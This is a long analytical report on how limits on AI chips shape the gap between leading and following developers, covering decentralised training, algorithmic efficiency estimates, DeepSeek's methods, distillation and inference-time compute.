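Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchange per round, so machines spent 94.5% of the time computing. Judging from the batch size, each machine ran at about 24% of its chips' peak speed while computing, which is normal for a data centre. But 70 seconds is too short for the link speeds they give, 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so fetching 19 of them at that download speed takes about ten minutes. The figures would fit if each of a machine's eight chips had that bandwidth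 to itself. A participant with a single 500-megabit line would spend at most about two-thirds of the time computing.

Slow links were a small part of the disadvantage. At the reported pace the run took about 80 days, while 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would do the same computation in about four hours. Fewer machines also joined than the team had planned for, so it had to extend the training schedule to get through the text.

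DiLoCo also requires every group to hold a complete copy of the model, so the smallest machine's memory limits the model's size. A Covenant participant needed hardware that rents for about $50 an hour. An alternative is to split the layers between machines, which then have to send intermediate results at every step. Doubling a model's width doubles that traffic but quadruples the computing, so connection speed matters less as models grow.

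Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a run that used this second approach. It split a model of 100 billion parameters into 16 stages, each on a single A100, and ran three copies of the whole chain in five US data centres. Compression cut each transfer between stages from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. The chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have side by side and spent 18% of the time synchronising the three copies, so the run went at roughly half the speed of a data centre. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped after two days to save money. The run showed that the software works, but it did not produce a useful model. A model of this size needs about 2 trillion tokens, which would take seven years at Orion's 9,000 tokens per second.

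The crypto newsletter writer Victor reports a larger training demonstration in *Bittensor This Week*, with 176 billion parameters across four machines. The blockchain company 0G advertises another larger run, with 107 billion parameters, but it used simulated links inside a test system. Neither source provides a finished model to compare.

The newest finished model, Teutonic-I, avoids joint training. Competitors downloaded the current best version, improved it however they liked and submitted the result, and a new version won only if it predicted text measurably better. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* reports 203 winning versions in 70 days. The model averages 62% over 11 tests, against 58% for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. The developers haven't named the training datasets or said whether they checked them for test questions, so the scores may be too high. The method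 also doesn't pool chips as a frontier run needs, because competitors work on rival versions and only the winner's work is kept.

The networks are fragile. The head of the team that trained Covenant-72B left Bittensor a month after announcing the model, accusing a Bittensor co-founder of controlling the network centrally. The network's currency fell by at least a fifth within hours. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says the people who took over planned a trillion-parameter run for that May. Their contest for the far smaller Teutonic-I began in June.

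### Whether volunteer networks can catch up

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, frontier runs were about 1,000 times larger. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031.

The recent runs suggest slower growth. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and about 15 months later Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23, eight times as much. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, about the same rate as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to overturn a five-year trend, but they don't support the 20-fold figure.

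Epoch AI thinks internet links will not be the limit on these networks, because better compression and overlapping exchange leave room for much larger runs than today's. Ege Erdil, also of Epoch AI, had earlier told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Covenant-72B, released after both statements, supports the more optimistic view up to 72 billion parameters.

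The harder problem is finding enough chips. Epoch AI looked at two precedents, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A training network of that size could do a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4, in 100 days. Kryś, Sharma and Egan caution that protein simulation is a very different kind of work, so the FLOP count doesn't carry over directly to training. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is six times the largest run of 2025, and a frontier growing fivefold a year would reach that size in a little over a year. Epoch AI therefore expects internet-trained models to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade, though perhaps not very far behind.

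### A frontier run split into small clusters

Rahman looked at a better-funded case, in which one developer buys all the chips but keeps them in small clusters joined by 100-megabit internet links. Each cluster has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the size above which a proposed international treaty would require registration. Rahman asked how much compute and money a training run on this setup would take within two years.

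Rahman's model multiplies the separate losses:

share kept = steps factor × compression factor × groups factor × layer-splitting factor

Exchanging updates infrequently loses 2% to 10% of the compute, and compressing them 150-fold loses about 1%. The groups factor accounts for most of the loss, ranging from 0.90 to 0.15. The last factor applies only when several clusters share one copy of the model and have to compress the data passed between layers.

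A further loss arises because a small cluster can hold only a small model. When the compute budget is large, the developer has to train that small model on far more text than is efficient. Rahman converts this into quality-adjusted compute, the amount a centralised developer would need for an equally good model:

| Target, in centralised FLOP | Clusters | Hardware cost | Share of compute kept | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
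|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 26% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

From the second row to the last, the cost rises about 120-fold, but the quality-adjusted compute rises only about threefold. Rahman thinks the quality adjustment is too harsh when the extra training is modest, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. But the model in the last row trains on 51 times the efficient amount of text, which is much more than a modest excess.

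The share kept is higher in the last row because pairs of clusters hold one model between them and exchange data every three steps. But the chips then have to wait on slow links, and the percentage doesn't count that waiting time. The 4,706 clusters contain about 75,000 H100s. In one data centre, at 35% utilisation, those chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 44 days, while Rahman allows 740 days. If the scattered run needed all 740 days, it would take about 17 times as long.

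The two-year limit also assumes a world that has agreed to slow AI down. Long runs go out of date before they finish, so Rahman calculates the longest sensible one from the growth rates of chip performance, software efficiency and spending:

longest run = 1 ÷ (sum of the three growth rates)

At today's rates the limit is about four and a half months. To meet it, a developer would need more than five times as many chips as the table implies, and the extra groups would waste more compute.

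Rahman took the losses from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups, and extrapolated them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many groups. Covenant-72B did slightly better than Rahman's model predicted, but the model assumes that no cluster ever reports late and that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of fresh text. The estimates in the larger rows could be far too high or too low.

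### If a government or a large company supplied the chips

Epoch AI's forecast depends on volunteers failing to gather enough chips, so a wealthy backer could make it wrong. If a government lent a network 100,000 chips, the 1,000-fold gap would shrink. The losses Rahman describes would remain, because they come from splitting the run into many groups.

A backer with that much hardware could also build a data centre or connect a few large sites with private fibre, which would waste a few percent of the compute instead of most of it. Even if the chips were already scattered, moving them into one building would usually cost far less than losing nine-tenths of their work. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, told the publication Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre compute for frontier training. Those companies can also adopt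 any method the volunteers invent, so better versions of DiLoCo help them as well as the volunteers.

The objection is stronger when the backer has a few large sites and no fast fibre between them. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, the update of a model with 2 trillion parameters would take about 44 seconds to send over an ordinary 10-gigabit business line. That is fast enough for DiLoCo, though the same line would be far too slow for exchanging data at every step. By Epoch AI's rule, splitting a run into three groups would take about 24% more compute, and probably less for a very large model. The run of 10^27 FLOP across China's three largest known sites would then take about six and a half months, instead of under six with private fibre.

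## How far better algorithms make up for missing hardware

The calculations so far assumed a training run of fixed size and worked out how long a given set of chips would take to complete it. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so a developer that can't get more chips can also wait for better algorithms to shrink the run. However, the leaders can use the same methods on far more chips.

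### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so researchers have to infer the gains from better algorithms using public scores and rough compute estimates. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, explains that the simplest way is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how fast that amount falls. Few models sit at any one level, so this method can give absurd answers. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 240-million-fold gain.

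Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon and a simple statistical model:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The growth rates are logarithmic, so adding two of them means multiplying the growth factors they represent. The estimate of γ comes from comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because developers train all the models in a family by nearly the same methods. The result was about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

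The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. At a γ of 0.45, that growth requires 14 times as much effective compute each year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 3.5. These inputs are rounded, but the full calculation also gives 3.5, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. The result depends heavily on γ. It would be more than 7 if γ were 0.35, and about 2 if γ were 0.55.

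*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same idea to capability scores combined from many benchmarks, using three generations of Llama models. The overall estimate is about sixfold a year, but the separate estimates for the three generations are fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold.

Other researchers use different methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts with the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score, uses only open models to remove the effect of competition, and divides out the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the training data and model size fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, tracks the cheapest model to reach each level that an earlier model had reached, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The *International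 AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a study from 2024.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | – | Algorithms alone, with fixed data and model size |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | – | Price of running open models |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | – | 2–6× | Compute needed for equal performance |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9–37× | Time horizons |
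| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1–50× | Stitched benchmark scores |
| Ho | 10× | 2–50× | Best guess, including post-training |
| MIRI | 60× | – | Catching up with a level already reached |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. Gundlach's figure excludes gains from better data. MIRI's probably includes savings from training on a stronger model's outputs and from tuning a model for the tests, which are easier for a follower to get than for the leader. A figure between 3 and 10 seems reasonable for the leaders' own progress, though none of these methods would reveal it if the true figure were 2.

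### What a year's gain is worth in chips

A 10^26 FLOP training run keeps 100,000 H100s busy for 33 days. After a year of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress, the same capability needs 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 28,600 H100s could finish in the same time. On Ascend 910Cs at Huawei's reported 30% utilisation, the number of chips needed falls from 154,000 to 44,000. The H100 count would be roughly 50,000 at the slow end of the 95% interval for algorithmic progress and 2,700 at the fast end.

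A year of progress therefore outweighs the penalty for using a weaker chip, and this yearly rate can be used to convert a shortage of compute into a delay. But progress only reduces the compute needed to match last year's capability. Suppose the leader can do a training run of 10^27 FLOP and a follower one of 10^26. If both adopt methods that are 3.5 times as efficient, their effective compute rises to 3.5 × 10^27 and 3.5 × 10^26. The follower can do things it couldn't do before, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect, and the leader can do things nobody could do before, which they call the performance effect. The gap is still tenfold, so Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, judges every trick a follower might use by whether it helps the follower more than the leader.

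The leader's extra hardware can become less useful if the leader runs into a limit that the follower hasn't reached. The supply of good human-written text may be one such limit. If the leader has already trained on nearly all of it, having ten times the chips helps less than it used to, while the follower still has unused text to train on. Developers generate synthetic text to get around this, but outsiders can't tell how well it works at the largest scale.

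After GPT-4, OpenAI chose to make the model cheaper and faster rather than smarter, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), and by December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o. OpenAI had meanwhile moved on to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and the gap opened again.

A follower can also gain on the leader if a hardware shortage pushes it to find more efficient algorithms first. Its training runs are smaller, so it loses less when a risky idea fails and can try such ideas more often. The shortage also gives it more reason to try them.

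### DeepSeek's savings

The usual example is DeepSeek's V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). At $2 per chip-hour, V3's run cost about $5.6 million. That figure became famous a month later, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and technology shares fell around the world.

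The $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run. It left out earlier experiments, failed attempts and salaries, and DeepSeek priced the chips as if it had rented them, not bought them. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as they later did at MiniMax and Z.ai, the full compute bill would have been $25 million to $45 million. DeepSeek could also draw on High-Flyer's two data centres. V3 was still cheap for its quality, but a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have made it.

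The savings themselves were real. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists three:

- **Multi-head latent attention.** As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. DeepSeek compressed this store, which is called the KV cache and takes up a lot of memory.
- **A better mixture of experts.** V3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 uses all of them.
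- **Multi-token prediction.** The model learns to predict several tokens ahead at each position, so it learns more from the same text.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. The comparison with Llama slightly overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Meta chose an older design that was less risky to train. Published estimates put the saving from mixture of experts alone at twofold, and other companies were already using it.

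DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after the preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and came close to it on several benchmarks. Ho estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and very roughly guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1. DeepSeek had found real savings, but the main idea, training a model to reason at length, came from OpenAI. DeepSeek also published its methods, so the leading labs could adopt them. Ho doubts that labs with little compute will keep inventing better methods than richer labs, which can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

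DeepSeek released V4, its next major model, in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three main changes from V3, including two new kinds of attention that alternate between layers and store earlier text in compressed form. One shrinks the KV cache fourfold along the length of the text and then uses only part of it. The other compresses the cache more heavily and uses all of it. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the resulting cache at about 2% of the size that a common older design needs, which makes it practical to process a million tokens at once.

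The other two changes concern training. In a normal model, each layer adds its result to a running total that passes to the next layer. V4 has several such streams and mixes them. The weights into each stream add up to one, as do the weights out of each stream, so that signals neither explode nor fade in a deep model. DeepSeek also replaced its optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters to reduce error, with Muon, which other researchers published in 2024. DeepSeek credits Muon with faster and more stable training.

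Most of the measured savings in V4 come when people use the model, especially on long texts. That helps a lab whose customers and researchers compete for the same chips, but DeepSeek admitted that it still lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. McGuire, one of three analysts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), thinks Chinese labs are largely keeping pace with American ones in algorithmic efficiency. Keeping pace doesn't make up for having less compute. US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3 but not those it used for V4. If the officials are right, V4 is weaker evidence of what good algorithms can do on poor hardware.

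### Whether discovery needs many chips

Once a method is public, everyone benefits from it. But if finding new methods takes large experiments, a shortage of chips also slows gains in algorithmic efficiency.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware. The totals are often tiny. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 35% utilisation could do that in a day and a half. Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no FLOP, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and need only a brief test. Some of these still require a lot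 of hardware. The work on ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted the techniques that researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. They could have developed about half of them if nobody could have used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

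The catalogue leaves out failed attempts, earlier work that a paper built on, later tests at larger scale, everything the closed labs kept secret, and all of post-training. It counts each technique once, whether it made training 5% more efficient or changed the field, so half of the techniques could account for far less than half of the gain. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had no reason to save compute, and many could have managed with smaller experiments. The FLOP needed to develop a technique has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median technique of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which is still little for a large Chinese company but a lot for a university.

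In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute old techniques save at different scales. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the standard design for language models before 2017, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less at an easy target and 29 times less at a harder one, because its advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to the typical large run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimate that even an early Transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

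Most other techniques that Gundlach and colleagues tested save a small share of compute, and that share is about the same at every scale. Combined with the move to Transformers, these techniques made the smallest models only about eight times as efficient. The Transformer and the discovery that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on account for 88% of the total gain to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The researchers conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from algorithms, and that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

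However, their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune Transformers and very little time tuning large LSTMs, which may explain some of the gap. American and Chinese labs both use Transformers, so both already have that gain. Scale-dependence puts the lab with less compute at a disadvantage only when another such technique appears.

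Josephson's team tested several techniques on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Together, the techniques that help at any size made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did not improve training at this size, although it became important in much larger models. Josephson thinks nearly all the historical gain has come from techniques that, like this one, help only in large models, which makes access to many chips a research advantage. The team tested only one small model and relied partly on the literature to decide which techniques need large models, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether one counts the Transformer among them.

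Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few labs can afford frontier-scale experiments. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s. People who do this work tend to agree with Josephson. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

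Both sides cite the Transformer as evidence. Its inventors needed only eight chips to develop it, but they could not have seen at that scale how much compute it would save at the scale of 2023. A lab with little compute can probably still have good ideas, but it will struggle to tell which of them to use in its one big training run.

Whitfill and colleagues model research in a way that allows a guess at the worst case, in which a lab has to discover everything itself:

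growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

In this model, algorithmic efficiency gets harder to improve as it rises. If two labs' compute budgets for experiments grow equally fast, their efficiency eventually does too, but the lab with less compute stays at a lower level. A lab with a tenth of the compute would be less efficient by a factor of 10^(λ/β), where λ/β measures how strongly long-run efficiency depends on experiment compute. With an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, that is about ninefold, on top of the tenfold gap in compute. If researchers' labour supplies two-thirds of the input to research and both labs have equally good staff, the efficiency gap shrinks to about twofold. The model assumes, without testing, that compute limits research, so these figures show only how much the result depends on the role of people. They also leave out copying of other labs' algorithms.

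### Better text

A good deal of "algorithmic" progress comes from better training data. At Ho's tenfold yearly rate, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a million-fold gain, and the two models' designs don't differ enough to explain a gain that large. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that until recently most of the progress came from cleaner, more carefully chosen and often synthetic text.

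*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and Han from September 2026, supports this at small scale. They trained models on every combination of the public recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newest recipe with the newest text was about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, well short of the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too, and that the experiment understates the value of better recipes, which kept ever larger runs from breaking down.

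If they are even partly right about data, that helps a developer short of chips, because no export control covers cleaning text. But good data is expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it. Surge AI, a data supplier, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

### Copying the leader

A follower can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff, or work backwards from what its products do. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs had reasoning models within months of o1. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models took 8.5 months to match o1's first version and only five to six months to match the first strong coding agents. They warn, however, that developers can tune their models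 for public benchmarks.

A lab that copies a method avoids the search for it but still has to do the training run. Even if it understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so reading the leaders' papers clearly hasn't removed their need to experiment. Leaders copy followers too, most easily when the followers publish everything.

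Open weights give a follower a finished model. The Shenzhen team that refined DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei chips skipped pretraining, the most expensive stage. The weights don't come with the training data, though, and the leading US labs keep their best models closed, so a lab that builds on open weights starts behind the frontier.

Distillation gets round this, because it needs only the model's answers. The follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. (Strictly, distillation means training on the stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token, but most people now use the word for both.) DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Ho collected what happened when DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller Qwen models, whose developer is Alibaba:

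| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH and AIME are sets of competition mathematics problems, and AIME is the harder of the two. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. Even the smallest Qwen model learned most of the routine mathematics but hardly any of the science. Distillation saves orders of magnitude of pre-training compute when measured on MATH, but only several times when measured on GPQA.

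Labs can get enough text for distillation. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, and Ho estimates that MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. Ho guesses that distillation lets a lab get close to the frontier across a broad range of tasks with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. The evidence is patchy, as Ho admits, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. A lab also still has to do its own reinforcement learning for its model to reason well in varied settings.

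A lab can't distil skills that don't appear in the leading model's answers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but scored only 32% on a test of writing software exploits, where the leading US models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learned largely from Claude, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so few answers to them ended up in its training data. But GLM-5.2 scored even lower, and Chinese labs may simply have trained less on this kind of task.

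### Measures against distillation

By April 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all publicly accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, but Anthropic had also accused Moonshot and MiniMax, so the totals probably cover all three. The US companies have a commercial interest in making their rivals' success look borrowed, but accounts on that scale are hard to explain as ordinary use.

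In April, the day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House's science office formally accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese, of extracting capabilities from US models on an industrial scale. The State Department instructed its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, and the administration promised to look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. The accused firms faced few real consequences at that point. Jessica Brandt, another of the Council's analysts, proposed financial sanctions, blacklisting by the Commerce Department, and better information sharing between the US labs. That summer Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable.

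Blocking accounts is difficult when a distiller's questions look like any customer's. Holding a model back works better, because nobody outside the company can learn from its answers before release. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and that Anthropic may have finished Mythos about 114 days before it released Fable to the public. A leader that kept its best model to itself would end distillation of it, but would also lose the sales that help pay for its next chips.

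## The shift towards inference-time compute

A developer that can't match the leader's training run can use more compute to run the finished model. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 made this common in 2024, since they write out long reasoning and every token of it takes compute. Developers can also have a model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or run it as an agent that executes programs, reads the results and tries again.

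### How much training it can replace

Repeated attempts are the easiest case to calculate. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in a hundred. But somebody has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that must pass tests and hard for legal advice. A model that can't solve the problem at all gains nothing from extra attempts.

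Estimates differ on how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a one-for-one rate, at which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. In *How well does RL scale*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, cites earlier estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute needs about 32 times as much inference compute per task to match the leader's performance.

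Whether this tradeoff saves compute overall depends on the number of tasks. Suppose the leader trains with 10^27 FLOP and the follower with 10^26, and both models use 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-R1 does. Each token then takes about 74 billion FLOP. If the leader's model needs a million tokens for a task, it uses 7 × 10^16 FLOP and the follower's uses 2.3 × 10^18. After about 400 million tasks, the follower's extra inference compute cancels out its saving on training. A lab that wants to solve a few thousand hard problems would still use far less compute in total, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could lose the whole saving within days.

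A developer that expects to sample a model heavily should train it differently. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) consider the compute used for both training and sampling. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and generating one token in each of k attempts takes about 2 × N × k FLOP. A smaller model is worse at each attempt but can make more attempts with the same compute. From 106 trained models, they concluded that the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. All of their models had fewer than a billion parameters and the test questions were easy, so the right balance for a frontier model could be quite different. A smaller model would suit a developer with weak chips because it needs less memory.

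### Where the returns fall off

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how scores rise with the number of tokens a model may use. It ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger token budgets than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was right.

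| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

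The two software benchmarks look flat partly because their usual budgets are already large. Extra tokens hardly help on HealthBench. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varies a lot between models, and the two oldest models level off earlier than most of the newer ones.

Hacking tasks show larger gains. In an earlier AISI study of such tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the length of tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate. For the best models, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened this time horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14.

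Extra tokens also help newer models more than older ones, so the gap between them widens as the budget grows. This makes it harder for a follower to make up for a weaker model with more inference, because the leader can also use more tokens and gains more from them.

Long agent sessions eventually become less efficient than repeated fresh starts. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens each on 14 open-ended problems, where a solution can always be improved. It rated the results on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Restarting from scratch and keeping the best result gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Some agents beat that rate at first because they could build on their earlier work, but all fell below it by the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, three parallel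 sessions with a total of 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. Parallel sessions don't need to communicate, so a developer with scattered chips can run each one wherever it has spare capacity.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving on a problem once they had used as many tokens as they were allowed per problem in training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens per problem would not benefit from a million. Some newer models keep improving past their training limit, but Tillman dates this to about the last year and suspects it may hold only in some domains.

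The cost of running an AI agent can rise steeply before its performance stops improving. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses METR's measurements to divide an agent's cost on a task by the hours a human would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, as much as a software engineer in METR's data. Ord suspects that METR's estimated prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. But the cost of xAI's Grok 4 also rose, from 40 cents per human hour at its cheapest to $13 at the point where additional spending began to bring smaller gains.

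After a capability first appears, the cost of reaching the same level falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for a similar score, at about a third of the cost. A follower can therefore afford last year's best performance fairly soon, though the current best remains expensive for everyone.

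### Why weak and scattered chips lose less

To write one token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses for it. For a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, stored in 8 bits each, that means moving 37 gigabytes out of memory to do only 74 billion FLOP. Dividing each chip's peak speed and memory bandwidth by those amounts gives two limits:

| Chip | Tokens per second the arithmetic allows | Tokens per second the memory allows |
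|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 13,400 | 89 |
| Ascend 910C | 10,200 | 86 |
| Nvidia B200 | 30,400 | 216 |

When a chip handles one request at a time, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The 910C is 24% slower than the H100 at arithmetic but only 3% slower at generating text this way. In practice, companies process many requests together so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, which brings the limits set by arithmetic and memory bandwidth much closer together. But for every new token, the chip also has to read each request's KV cache, the stored results for its earlier text. Memory bandwidth therefore remains important for long documents and long agent sessions.

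Chips designed to satisfy US limits on arithmetic speed, such as Nvidia's H20, can therefore be good at inference. Huawei's Ascend 950DT also becomes more competitive for inference. At Epoch AI's guessed prices, Nvidia's advantage per dollar is in arithmetic, not memory bandwidth, and much of that advantage disappears when a model is generating text.

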